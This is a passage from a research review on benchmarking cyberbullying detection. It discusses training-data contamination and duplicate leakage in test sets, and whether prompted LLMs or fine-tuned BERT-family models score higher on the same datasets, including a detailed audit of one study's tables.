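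The formula assumes that the memorised posts are as difficult as the rest. If the model would have labelled them all correctly anyway, its score stays at 78%. If it would have labelled them all incorrectly, the score rises to 98%. Posts with wrong or unusual labels fall mostly into the second case, because a model that had not memorised them would usually choose a different label. Contamination can therefore raise a score above the maximum that label noise allows for a model that has not seen the posts.

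### Experiments with planted test data

Labelled test posts seen in pretraining can inflate a model's score only if the model both stores the labels and uses them. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured these separately. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia mixed with many copies of a labelled dataset, but kept some test items out. To measure memorization, they hid the label and compared how often the model filled it in correctly for seen and unseen items. They then fine-tuned the model on the task and measured exploitation as the difference in accuracy between seen and unseen test items.

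With 200 copies of SST-5, a set of film-review sentences sorted into five classes, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorization was 15 points but exploitation was under 1, so a model can memorize labels and gain almost nothing from them. Copies in the first third of pretraining raised accuracy by up to 17 points, while copies at the end did not raise it under the usual training schedule.

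Classifying short sentences is close to detecting cyberbullying, but the copied sentences made up a much larger share of the training data than tweets probably would for an LLM. A hundred copies of 2,000 sentences, at about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) each, come to 4 million tokens, compared with 60 million tokens of Wikipedia in the main set-up. The 47,000 Kaggle tweets contain perhaps 1.4 million tokens, so even a thousand copies of them would make up only about 0.01% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. The models were also small and fine-tuned, so the percentages reported for them don't carry over to a prompted LLM.

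Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic mixture in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. They trained two language models with 8 billion parameters in the same way on 500 billion tokens, except that one also saw up to 256 copies of certain test questions. They then compared the two models' scores on tests of 500 questions, 30% of which were contaminated. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

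| Contaminated questions | Copies | Error without correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy | 64 or 256 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium | 64 or 256 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 64 or 256 | 29.2 | 15.4 |

One copy made little difference. At 16 copies, the error of 6.4 points on the whole test corresponds to about 21 points on the contaminated questions. When those questions were hard, the error of 29.2 points was close to the maximum of 30, so the model must have gone from wrong to right on nearly all of them. Easy questions left almost no room for improvement, as in the calculation above.

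The correction requires the developer to plant some test questions in the training data on purpose. Since the developer knows which questions the model has seen, it can learn how a memorized question differs from a new one in the probabilities that the model assigns. The corrected score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i k_i + (1-m_i)\,y_i\right]$$

where $m_i$ is the estimated probability that question $i$ is contaminated, $k_i$ the probability that the model would have got it right without contamination, and $y_i$ is 1 if its answer was right and 0 if not. Wei and colleagues estimated $k_i$ with the help of a second model. Ten planted questions were enough to calibrate a simpler method that relies on $m_i$ alone. The full correction worked well when contamination was random and substantial, but made matters much worse when only easy questions were contaminated. An outside researcher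 testing GPT-5.6 on the Kaggle tweets cannot use the method at all without OpenAI's help.

Choosing one of four answers is similar to choosing one of six labels, so this evidence is probably the best available guide to contamination in cyberbullying tests. It suggests that a dataset is little cause for concern if it appears once or twice in the training data, but a serious problem if it appears dozens of times. We don't know how many copies of the Kaggle tweets remain in training data after developers filter it.

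Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, also used a four-choice task, but one with answers that could not be worked out from the task alone. Each of 2,048 small programming tasks had an arbitrary key, and only a private list matched keys to values. Singh trained two LoRA versions of each model, each on half of the list, and compared their answers to the same task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, from about 25%, which is chance level. An arbitrary label convention is similar, because nobody can infer it from the post. But Singh fine-tuned the models on every answer dozens of times, and ran the LoRA additions at only 28% to 44% of full scale. The experiment is therefore better evidence that exposure raises scores than of how much it would raise them on tweets.

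In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which the model writes out a solution. They pretrained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Ten copies or fewer had little effect on the share of problems solved, while around 100 copies raised it sharply to near the maximum. Higher temperatures and longer solutions reduced the gains, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the memorized text. Neither protects a cyberbullying test, because the answer is a word or two and researchers usually set the temperature to zero.

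The gains in mathematics vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the problems, but Singh's gains barely changed after paraphrasing. This is probably because Singh's tasks kept the keys that let the model look up the answers. A tweet has no such key unless it contains an unusual name or hashtag. Rewording the test posts could therefore expose memorized labels, though it might also remove slang or make an insult plainer. A fair check would include a model that has never seen the dataset, to measure how much rewording alone changes the score.

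### Testing a closed model

Searching a model's training data is the clearest way to tell whether it has seen a test post, but this is possible only if the developer publishes the data. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, searched four open collections of training text for 82 test sets and did not find 67 of them. This result is less reassuring for cyberbullying, because they searched only for datasets with at least two input texts per item, such as a question and a passage, which excludes sets of single tweets. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the nearest equivalent for closed models, a tool that checks whether test items appear in Bing results or in the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A match proves only that the developer could have collected the post.

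Completion tests work on closed models. A researcher gives the model the first rows of the Kaggle file and asks for the next one, or gives it half a tweet and asks for the rest. Tabmemcheck, a software package described in the same survey, automates several such tests for tables. If a model reproduces an obscure tweet word for word, it has almost certainly seen the text, and if it also produces the next row, it has probably seen the file. A correct label is much weaker evidence, because a good classifier would often get the label right without having seen it.

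A model that fails to complete a row from a dataset may still have seen it in training. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some services block output that closely matches training data, and that a model can benefit from data it cannot reproduce. With abusive tweets, a tester could also mistake a refusal for a lack of memory.

Perplexity tests look for text that the model finds suspiciously predictable. For a post of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

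$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A low value may mean that the model has seen the post, or just that the post is a common phrase. Wei and colleagues tested four measures like this. For questions seen 64 or 256 times, the chance that a seen question got a more suspicious score than an unseen one was at least 98%. For questions seen once, it was between 52% and 56%, barely better than chance. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) considers current methods that don't search the training data ineffective for accurate detection. Many closed services also don't return probabilities for text that the user supplies, so these tests can't be used on them.

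Another approach is to test whether a model has memorized the order of a dataset. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, split a dataset into blocks and calculated for each block $i$

$$s_i = \log p(\text{original order}) - \text{mean}\left[\log p(\text{shuffled order})\right]$$

A model that has never seen the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, so the average of $s_i$ should be close to zero. A statistical test then shows whether the average is too high to be due to chance. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the method reliably detected test sets of about 1,000 items that had appeared in the training data ten or more times, and sometimes detected one that had appeared only twice.

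Unlike the other tests, this one can show contamination with a known risk of false alarms. But it assumes that every order of the items was equally likely. A file that lists all tweets about age before all tweets about religion breaks this assumption and can cause a false alarm, because any model assigns higher probability to similar tweets when they are next to each other. Shuffling only within each class would reduce the problem. The test also needs probabilities for long stretches of text, and it doesn't measure how many points the model gained from contamination.

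No published test of a current LLM on a cyberbullying or hate-speech dataset seems to have used any of these methods. *HateModerate* (2023) comes close, but it only took the precaution of leaving out examples that the hate-speech detectors under test might have seen in training. Sainz and colleagues' tables of contaminated test sets include no hate-speech dataset, but contributors chose which datasets to report and mostly chose popular general benchmarks. Inflated scores on the Kaggle tweets are therefore a documented risk, but no one has measured the inflation, so no one can responsibly subtract a fixed number of points to correct for it.

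### Posts newer than the model

For a closed model, the most convincing safeguard is to test it on posts written and labelled after its training data ends. The model then has no access to the labels, as long as the developer has not updated it since and it cannot search the web during the test.

Muminovic collected his YouTube comments in 2024 and 2025, and they come close to meeting this standard. Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024 with training data up to August 2023, OpenAI gives June 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-4.1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024. All three models were available before Muminovic finished collecting the comments in May 2025, so they were not trained on the labels he later published.

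GPT-4.1 may have seen some of the comments, since a comment downloaded in April 2024 could be years old, but not Muminovic's labels for them. YouTube dates its comments, so a researcher could compare the scores on comments posted before June 2024 with the scores on later ones. Without that check, the results are only partial evidence against contamination, though they still show that GPT-4.1 can reach an F1 of 0.863 without having memorized the labels.

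This advantage does not last, because a model trained in 2026 may have seen both the published comments and their labels. Keeping part of each new dataset private would let researchers test later models on it.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new posts doesn't directly measure how much contamination raised the old score. If a model scores 85% on an old dataset and 80% on a new one, the new posts may be harder or follow a different labelling rule. Testing a second model whose training ended before either dataset came out would help to separate these explanations. If the second model's score drops by four points, contamination can account for only about one point of the first model's five-point drop. This test is difficult to run for the Kaggle tweets, because hardly any usable LLM is older than 2020.

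### The same post in training and test

Researchers usually evaluate a fine-tuned model by splitting a dataset at random, for example into 80% for training and 20% for testing. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* did this for every dataset that came without a fixed split. If a post appears twice in the dataset and one copy is in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The fine-tuned model can then repeat the label it learned for that post, an advantage that a zero-shot model doesn't have.

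In *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024) counted duplicates in 20 social media datasets, five of them about offensive language. They also fine-tuned BERTweet, a BERT-family model for tweets, before and after removing training posts that closely matched a test post, and kept the test posts the same.

| Dataset | Posts | Left without exact copies | Left without near-copies | F1, all training posts | F1, near-copies removed |
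|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 16,909 | 99.7% | 79.0% | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| OLID | 14,100 | 99.7% | 81.6% | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Founta | 99,996 | 91.9% | 81.5% | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| HatEval | 19,600 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 78.2 | 80.2 |
| TBO | 4,000 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 69.4 | 69.2 |

About a fifth of the Waseem, OLID and Founta posts are copies or near-copies, but removing them hardly changed the scores. The largest fall was 1.2 points, and on HatEval the score rose. Mu and colleagues set the threshold for near-copies at an edit distance of 20. If that means 20 changed characters, some of the near-copies may not be real duplicates, since two quite different short tweets could fall within that distance.

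Even the exact copies had less effect than expected. If Founta's copies come in pairs, about 13% of its test posts also appear in the training set. In Mu and colleagues' rumour datasets, models got about 99% of such posts right. If a classifier did as well on Founta's copied posts and got 86% of the others right, the copies would add 1.7 points of accuracy, but the measured difference was 0.1 points. Many of the repeated tweets are probably spam, which the classifier would recognize without having seen a copy.

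The leak can have a much larger effect. On Twitter 16, a small set of rumours, F1 fell from 62.6 to 43.0 when Mu and colleagues removed near-copies of test posts from the training data. On tweets about Covid vaccines, doing the same cut BERTweet's lead over zero-shot GPT-4o from 3.1 points to 1.4.

There are reasons to expect duplicates in the Kaggle tweets, although Mu and colleagues did not examine them. They found that datasets with many duplicates usually came from keyword searches, which also supplied most of the Kaggle bullying tweets. Wang and colleagues also merged several older collections. *Exploration and Evaluation of Bias in Cyberbullying Detection with Machine Learning* (2024) found that Wang and colleagues' pool shared 205 entries with another cyberbullying dataset before the final sampling, so training on one and testing on the other is not a fully independent test either.

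A moderate number of duplicates would not overturn the results on the Kaggle tweets. If 10% of the test tweets had a duplicate in the training set and RoBERTa classified all of them correctly, its overall accuracy of about 87.5% would mean an accuracy of $(0.875-0.10)/0.90 = 86.1\%$ on the rest. Counting the duplicates would take a few minutes, and any study that fine-tunes a model on these tweets should report the number.

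Oversampling can cause a far worse leak. To balance a dataset, researchers sometimes copy the rare bullying posts several times. If each of these posts appears five times before an 80/20 split, the chance that a test copy has no duplicate in the training set is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. The score for the bullying class then mostly measures how well the model has memorized those posts. Splitting first and copying only the training posts avoids this.

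Information can also leak between training and test posts that share no wording. In the Twitter collection, researchers divided labelled batches of each user's tweets into single tweets, so each tweet has about six others from the same batch with the same label. After a random split, nearly every test tweet would have some of these in the training set, and a classifier could learn to recognize the user's favourite topic or target instead of bullying. Removing duplicates does not prevent this, so researchers need to keep all posts from one user, thread or video on the same side of the split.

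Few-shot prompts can have the same leak when a program selects examples by searching the labelled posts for ones similar to the test post. If the labelled posts include a near-copy of the test post, the program will tend to put it in the prompt with its label. An LLM fine-tuned with LoRA can benefit from both duplicates and contamination. Removing near-copies of the test posts from the labelled collection before training or example selection treats all these methods alike.

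## Prompted language models against fine-tuned BERT-family models on the same data

A comparison of a prompted LLM and a fine-tuned BERT on the same dataset is fair only if both have the same test posts, label set, input text, metric and tuning effort. Few cyberbullying studies meet all five conditions. The largest, from the University of Salerno, falls short on several, and its results on one of its four datasets don't reliably show which approach performs better.

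### What to hold fixed

The prompted model and the fine-tuned model should classify the same posts. Otherwise one may get an easier sample, and a paired test such as McNemar's is impossible. They should also choose from the same labels and be scored with the same average. Muminovic instead compared GPT-4.1's F1 for one class with BERT's average F1 over three classes.

The effect of preprocessing the input text is easier to overlook. Many researchers lowercase posts, delete common words such as "you" and "not", and cut the endings off the rest (stemming). The invented post to Mia would then read "nobodi want practic tomorrow lol stay home". A BERT-family model trained on thousands of posts in this form adapts to it. A prompted LLM has no such training, and the post no longer contains "you", which shows that someone is being addressed.

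Tuning effort covers everything a researcher tries before the final test. If the researcher tries fifty training settings for BERT but only one prompt for the language model, some of BERT's lead may come from the extra attempts. Both models should get a similar number of attempts, and the researcher should choose the best setting and the best prompt using posts outside the test set.

Identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison. *xList-Hate* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, is careful in most respects: it uses the same metric and protocol for zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and keeps each dataset's standard split. But it trains all its models with the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and a learning rate that suits a small encoder may be a poor choice for a model many times its size.

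Prompted and fine-tuned models can't be compared on equal numbers of labelled training posts, because prompting is meant to work without them. A study should report how many each model used.

### Twenty language models from May 2024

In *Exploring the Ability of Emerging Large Language Models to Detect Cyberbullying*, Cirillo, Desiato and colleagues (2024) tested 20 LLMs, 16 classical methods and 8 BERT-family models on four datasets. The first is the Kaggle tweets without the class "other cyberbullying", which leaves 39,115 tweets in five equal classes. The second, Cyberbullying EDA, has 16,848 tweets labelled "gender", "ethnicity" or "not cyberbullying", which the researchers cut to 1,970 per class. Its size and classes suggest that it is mostly the Waseem collection under another name. The other two are 4,960 Facebook comments and 3,358 Reddit comments, half of them bullying.

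The classical and BERT-family models were trained on 80% of each dataset. The LLMs were given a zero-shot prompt to identify the type of cyberbullying in the post from a list of labels without definitions. Each LLM ran three times. The table gives the best accuracy in each group, taken from the detailed results in the paper and its appendix.

| Dataset | Classes | BERT-family | Prompted LLM | Classical |
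|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle tweets | 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 (Claude 3 Sonnet) | 0.70 |
| Kaggle tweets | 2 | 0.94 | 0.71 (Llama 3 8B) | 0.88 |
| Cyberbullying EDA | 3 | 0.84 | 0.79 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.75 |
| Cyberbullying EDA | 2 | 0.81 | 0.74 (Claude 3 Sonnet) | 0.77 |
| Facebook | 2 | 0.62 | 0.70 (Claude 3 Sonnet) | 0.58 |
| Reddit | 2 | 0.79 | 0.75 (three models) | 0.63 |

The paper's conclusion describes the Claude and Mistral models as "highly competitive" with trained models. This description is fair for Reddit and arguably for the three-class tweets, but hardly for the Kaggle tweets, where the best LLM trails by 16 points with five classes and 23 with two.

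Cirillo and colleagues also conclude that LLMs beat classical methods when there are more than two classes, but this conclusion depends on how weak their classical methods were. Their random forest reached 0.70 on five classes of the Kaggle tweets, while Saquer and Abusaqer's reached 85% on all six, which should be harder. A classical method trained that well would have beaten Claude 3 Sonnet too.

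Three experts also rated the LLMs' explanations of their answers from 1 to 5 for clarity, coherence and relevance. Claude 3 Sonnet scored at least 4.4 throughout. Mistral-Large classified the three-class tweets about as well as ChatGPT, but its explanations for them scored 1.0. A fluent explanation is weak evidence that the label is right. For example, Dolly, an older open model, reported "insults and threats" in a post that only mocked someone for trying to seem deep.

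### Half the gap comes from one class

When all classes are the same size, accuracy is the average of the recalls. The gap between two models on $K$ classes is then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(r_k^{\text{BERT}} - r_k^{\text{LLM}}\right)$$

so each class contributes its own share. The next table does this for BERT Base, one of the four models that reached 0.94, and Claude 3 Sonnet on the five-class Kaggle tweets.

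| Class | F1, BERT | F1, Claude | Recall, BERT | Recall, Claude | Share of the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 8.6 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 6.4 |
| Not cyberbullying | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| Religion | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 | −0.2 |
| Ethnicity | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.4 |

Age and gender account for nearly all of the 16 points. Claude, which had seen no labelled examples, found slightly more of the religion and ethnicity tweets than BERT did.

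The low score on age is most likely due to a labelling convention. The keyword search used to build this class brought in many tweets that only mention bullying at school. Cirillo and colleagues illustrate the class with a tweet from someone whose school life improved after punching an abusive bully. The name "age-based cyberbullying" doesn't suggest that such a tweet belongs in the class, but a fine-tuned model is trained on thousands of similar examples. Claude's precision on age was 1.00, but it chose that label too rarely and classified most of the other age tweets as "gender" or "not cyberbullying".

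The search alone can't be the problem, because it supplied just as large a share of the ethnicity tweets, which Claude recognized almost perfectly. Those tweets usually name the group or contain a slur, so the label matches their content. If Claude were bad at reading tweets in general, it should have done badly on both classes.

The paper's table also gives random forest an F1 of 0.95 on age, but this figure may belong to another class because the table probably mixes up the classes. Several rows contain nearly the same set of values in a different order. CatBoost, another method built from decision trees, has 0.95 on religion and 0.57 on age, and random forest has the reverse. The overall accuracies are unaffected. If the 0.95 on age is correct, it would fit the argument well, since this random forest only counts words.

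The models also flagged fewer of the bullying tweets when the prompt offered only "cyberbullying" and "not cyberbullying" than when it offered five labels, although the two-label task should have been easier. Claude's published precision and recall imply that it labelled about 87% of the bullying tweets as some kind of bullying in the five-label task, compared with 57% in the two-label task. Claude 2.0 fell from 83% to 64% and Mistral-Large from 85% to 26%. The five-label prompt included "age-based" and "ethnicity-based", which probably showed the models how broadly the dataset uses the word "cyberbullying".

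This evidence is imperfect because the two versions of the prompt may also have contained differently processed text. Still, it suggests that the prompt causes much of the 23-point gap on the two-class task. Merging Claude's five-class answers into two classes would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.85, within nine points of the best trained model.

The gender gap is harder to explain because about 63% of the gender tweets are hand-labelled, so the search had less influence on them. Cirillo and colleagues report that Claude mostly classified the gender tweets it missed as religion or as harmless. Some of these could fit two classes, like the tweet about women's testimony that Wang and colleagues discuss. Others could be sexist remarks about women in general, which have no individual victim and are not bullying by most definitions. But Claude readily accepted hostile remarks about ethnic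 groups as bullying, so the lack of an individual victim can't be the whole explanation, and some of the gap may reflect a real weakness in the model.

The same class decides the result on Cyberbullying EDA. Claude 3 Haiku had higher recall than BERT Large on ethnicity (0.97 against 0.93) and on harmless tweets (0.85 against 0.77), and lower recall only on gender (0.55 against 0.82). The ethnicity class in that dataset contains many tweets about Islam and Muslims, which would be labelled as religion in the Kaggle dataset. A fine-tuned model learns its dataset's labelling rule, whereas Haiku handled these tweets well because religion was not one of the available classes.

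If the labelling convention explains all of the age gap and part of the gender gap, it accounts for somewhat more than half of the 16 points. A simple test would be to add one sentence to the prompt saying that "age" includes any tweet about bullying at school, and see how far Claude's recall on age rises above 0.55. The gains that Saeid and colleagues measured on the Kaggle tweets from adding three examples per class also suggest that the convention matters, though examples also show the model what answer format to use.

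### About 150 test tweets

The BERT-family models were tested on 20% of the Kaggle tweets, or 7,823. Cirillo and colleagues don't state how many tweets the LLMs classified, but the published scores imply that it was 150. More than 90 of the 100 recall values for the LLMs match a test set of 32 religion, 33 age, 32 gender, 30 ethnicity and 23 harmless tweets. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the recall values correspond to 31, 18, 19, 29 and 19 correct answers, respectively. Dividing each count by the published precision for that label gives the number of times Claude chose it, and these numbers add up to exactly 150. The same calculation gives 150 for Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Haiku.

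Claude 3 Sonnet gave 116 correct answers out of 150, so the confidence interval for its accuracy is 0.70 to 0.83. BERT's accuracy of 0.94 is far above that range, so the small sample does not explain the gap. The small sample does make the results for each class less certain. Claude's recall on age, for example, is based on 33 tweets and could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.70.

On Cyberbullying EDA, the scores of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet both point to a sample of about 190 tweets. Haiku's interval there is roughly 0.74 to 0.85, which includes BERT Large's 0.84. Picking the best of 20 models after the test also flatters the LLMs. Seven of them scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on this set. If all seven had a true accuracy of 0.75, the standard error of each score would be

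$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{190}} = 0.031$$

and the highest of seven independent scores would on average be $1.35\sigma$, or about four points, too high. The real effect is smaller because the models shared the same tweets, and one model may really be better. The BERT-family models hardly benefit from the same selection, as they differ by at most two points and were tested on over a thousand tweets. So the five-point gap could be chance, but it could also be larger than it looks.

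### Stemmed posts and chance-level scores

The methods section describes removing symbols and converting posts to lower case, but the sample prompts for the two-class task also contain stems such as "viru", "europ" and "incompet", and lack most small words. Cleaning also cut the average post to under ten words on three of the four datasets. This processing probably lowered the LLMs' two-class scores more than BERT's. The sample prompt for the five-class task contains an unprocessed tweet. If that is typical, stemming does not explain the 16-point gap on that task, but it may explain part of the gaps on Reddit and in both two-class Twitter tests.

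Twelve of the 20 LLMs scored 0.28 or less on the five-class tweets, where guessing would get 0.20. One of them, Llama 3 70B, has a reported accuracy of 0.28, but its recalls average 0.19, so even the 0.28 is doubtful. Mistral-Small has the strangest results. It identified 3% of the ethnicity tweets in this set and 84% of those in Cyberbullying EDA, and its ability to recognize ethnic insults can't explain so large a gap.

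The published precision values imply that Mistral-Small gave about 150 valid labels, spread over all five classes, with almost no relation to the tweets, so a wrong answer format doesn't seem to be the cause. A program that attached the labels to the wrong tweets would produce this pattern, as may have happened with GPT-3.5 in Missouri. Whatever the cause, these results make LLMs as a group look worse than they are. This matters less for the best LLM, Claude, whose results are clearly not random.

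On the three-class tweets, Dolly, Llama 2 70B and both Llama 3 models have identical results in every column except accuracy, which is 0.36 for Llama 3 70B and 0.29 for the others. The recalls and class sizes determine accuracy, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Four different models would not make exactly the same errors, so somebody probably copied a row. These rows can't support any conclusion about the Llama models, but they don't affect the best scores.

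### No reliable winner on Facebook

Claude 3 Sonnet has the same ten values for the Facebook comments as for the Reddit comments, including the precision and recall of each class. These are different datasets, so one of the two rows is almost certainly a copy, and the Facebook result depends on which one. If the Facebook row is genuine, Claude beat the best BERT-family model by eight points without any training. If it is the copy, the best LLM is Llama 3 70B with 0.60, two points behind BERT.

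The paper's text gives the best BERT-family models a score of 0.80 on both Cyberbullying EDA and Facebook, but its appendix lists about 0.80 for Cyberbullying EDA and 0.62 for Facebook. The text apparently uses the Cyberbullying EDA score for both datasets. Comparing that 0.80 with Claude's 0.70 on Facebook wrongly puts BERT ten points ahead, when the appendix score is lower than Claude's.

No method did well on these comments. BERT-family models trained on nearly 4,000 of them were right only 62% of the time on a balanced two-class task. Either the labels are very inconsistent or the cleaning removed what the annotators had reacted to.

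The Reddit result is more believable. DeBERTa and RoBERTa reached 0.79, while Claude 3 Haiku, Mistral-Next and Mistral-Small reached 0.75. The trained models were tested on only 672 comments, and even if the LLMs were tested on as many, a four-point difference would be within the margin of error. Training on nearly 2,700 labelled comments therefore improved the score very little over a two-sentence prompt that probably contained damaged text.

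### Other tests on cyberbullying

Kaddoura and Nassar (2024), in *Language Model-Based Approach for Multiclass Cyberbullying Detection*, compared BERT with Mistral 7B and Llama 3. BERT had the highest F1 on the multiclass task, at 83.67%. The abstract omits the other two models' scores and whether they were prompted or fine-tuned. If they were prompted, the result repeats the Salerno finding with smaller models. If they were fine-tuned, it would be evidence that BERT learns more from the same labels, which most of the studies below do not find.

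Prompted models have outperformed fine-tuned BERT in some comparisons. On CHNCI, Zhu and colleagues found that zero-shot Qwen-7B scored 13 points higher than a BERT trained on only 600 comments, with labels that a language model had helped to draft. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi (2025) found that GPT-4o did slightly better than a BERT with 81.5% accuracy. In both cases, BERT had far fewer labelled training posts than it had with the Kaggle tweets.

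Several other papers appear to test the same question but do not. *Assessing Text Classification Methods for Cyberbullying Detection on Social Media Platforms* (2024) reports 96% for RoBERTa, 95% for BERT and much lower scores for GPT-2 on one dataset, and concludes that generative models are less suitable for detecting cyberbullying. But GPT-2 was released by OpenAI in 2019 and cannot follow instructions as later models do, so its low scores are little evidence of how GPT-4 would perform.

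*Detecting harassment and defamation in cyberbullying with emotion-adaptive training* (2025) includes Llama 2 and Llama 3 and reports "zero-shot" and "few-shot" experiments. "Zero-shot" there means that the model was trained on 3,700 posts labelled for emotion and none labelled for bullying. "Few-shot" adds 291 posts labelled as harassment, defamation or neither. Only 20 of these are examples of defamation, so the experiment tests learning from scarce data. In both cases the researchers changed the models' weights, so the results are for fine-tuned models, not prompted ones.

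Even recent studies often don't compare prompted language models with fine-tuned BERT-family models. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Healthcare and Mental Health Through Early Cyberbullying Detection?* (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to an accuracy of 0.91 and a macro-F1 of 0.90, then used LLaMA to explain their classifications. This is a sensible way to combine the models, but the paper does not test whether LLaMA could also have done the classification. No published study seems to have tested one of the leading models of 2026 and a fine-tuned BERT on the same cyberbullying posts.

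### Fine-tuned language models as a third competitor

Fine-tuning an LLM separates the effect of model size from the effect of training on the dataset's labels. If the fine-tuned LLM does much better than the same LLM with a prompt, training on the labels matters, and if it also does much better than a fine-tuned BERT, the larger model matters too.

The cleanest test of what training on labelled data adds comes from hate-speech detection. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning, using the same instructions both times. The researchers counted "Yes." as "yes" so that the model wouldn't lose points for punctuation before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version was still clearly better. None of the few-shot prompts they tried matched the zero-shot prompt, so adding examples is not a dependable substitute for training.

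Pan and colleagues found a similar gap in detecting sexism. Zephyr, an LLM with 7 billion parameters, scored 86.8 after fine-tuning on 70% of the posts, while their best result with five examples per class was about 71. On the Kaggle tweets, Saeid and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B scored 0.83 with a few examples and 0.93 after fine-tuning with LoRA. These gains of about 16 and 10 points are close to the gap between Claude and BERT in the Salerno study.

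The gap between fine-tuned LLMs and fine-tuned encoders is much smaller. *From BERT to Qwen* (2025) trained DistilBERT, RoBERTa, Qwen and Gemma on the same splits of a hate-speech dataset and scored them the same way. The fine-tuned LLMs matched or slightly exceeded the encoders. Few-shot prompts did substantially better than zero-shot prompts, unlike in *From Specialization to Generalization*.

Most of BERT's advantage over prompting therefore comes from the labelled posts. Its only other advantage is that it needs less computing, since an LLM many times its size does about as well when both are trained on the same posts. A platform that already has thousands of labelled posts has good reason to start with BERT and to try an LLM only if BERT's errors are serious enough to justify the extra computing.

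### Does the pattern hold outside cyberbullying?

If training mostly teaches a dataset's labelling rule, it should help most where the rule is hard to guess. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) is a good test of this because some of its tasks have rules that are easy to guess and others don't. Almost everyone can recognize a negative opinion, and nearly all of the zero-shot LLMs matched or beat a BERT-like model trained on a large labelled dataset for sentiment. Sorting texts by genre or topic depends on written guidelines, and the BERT-like models beat most of the LLMs on those tasks. Some LLMs still kept up on every task, so a prompted model can sometimes match a trained one even when the rule is unfamiliar.

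Political scientists also use detailed coding rules. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that three fine-tuned models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters beat Gemini Flash, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3 at classifying political texts. It concludes that access to a large commercial model is no substitute for fine-tuning. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because Flash and Haiku are their companies' cheaper models.

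For hate speech in Urdu written with Latin letters, *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a small set of labelled examples raised GPT-3.5's F1 from 0.67 to 0.86. This gain is about as large as the gap between Claude and BERT on the Kaggle tweets. But GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and newer models that start from a higher zero-shot score may not improve as much.

Stronger models will probably not close every gap. The Kaggle set labels a former victim's complaint about school as bullying. A model that understands tweets better would be at least as sure that the complaint is not bullying, and would still be marked wrong. On the Reddit comments, where models from early 2024 were already within four points of BERT, a current model could well be ahead. The table below covers the comparisons with usable scores, which are accuracy unless marked otherwise.

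| Dataset | Fine-tuned model | Training posts | Score | Prompted model | Score | Fairness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle tweets, 5 classes (Cirillo and colleagues) | BERT Base | about 31,300 | 0.94 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.78 | Poor: LLM saw about 150 test tweets, bare prompt, labels favour training |
| Cyberbullying EDA, 3 classes (Cirillo and colleagues) | BERT Large | about 4,700 | 0.84 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.79 | Poor: LLM probably saw about 190 test tweets, gap may be chance |
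| Facebook (Cirillo and colleagues) | BERT Large | about 4,000 | 0.62 | Claude 3 Sonnet, or Llama 3 70B if Claude's row is a copy | 0.70 or 0.60 | Unusable until someone corrects the table |
| Reddit (Cirillo and colleagues) | RoBERTa | about 2,700 | 0.79 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.75 | Fair to poor: text probably stemmed, gap within the margin of error |
| Kaggle tweets, 6 classes (Saquer and Abusaqer) | RoBERTa | not stated | 0.87–0.88 | GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | Poor: batched prompts probably failed |
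| CHNCI (Zhu and colleagues) | BERT | 600 | 0.63 | Qwen-7B | 0.76 | Fair: little training data, LLM-assisted labels |
| Kaggle tweets (Saeid and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B with LoRA | about 35,000 | 0.93 (macro-F1) | Gemma-2-9B, 3 examples per class | 0.83 (macro-F1) | Good for the effect of training; no BERT-family model |
| Sexist posts (Pan and colleagues) | Zephyr | 70% of the set | 86.8 (F1) | Best model with 5 examples per class | about 71 (macro-F1) | Fairly good, but not about bullying |

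## How many labelled posts a prompt can replace

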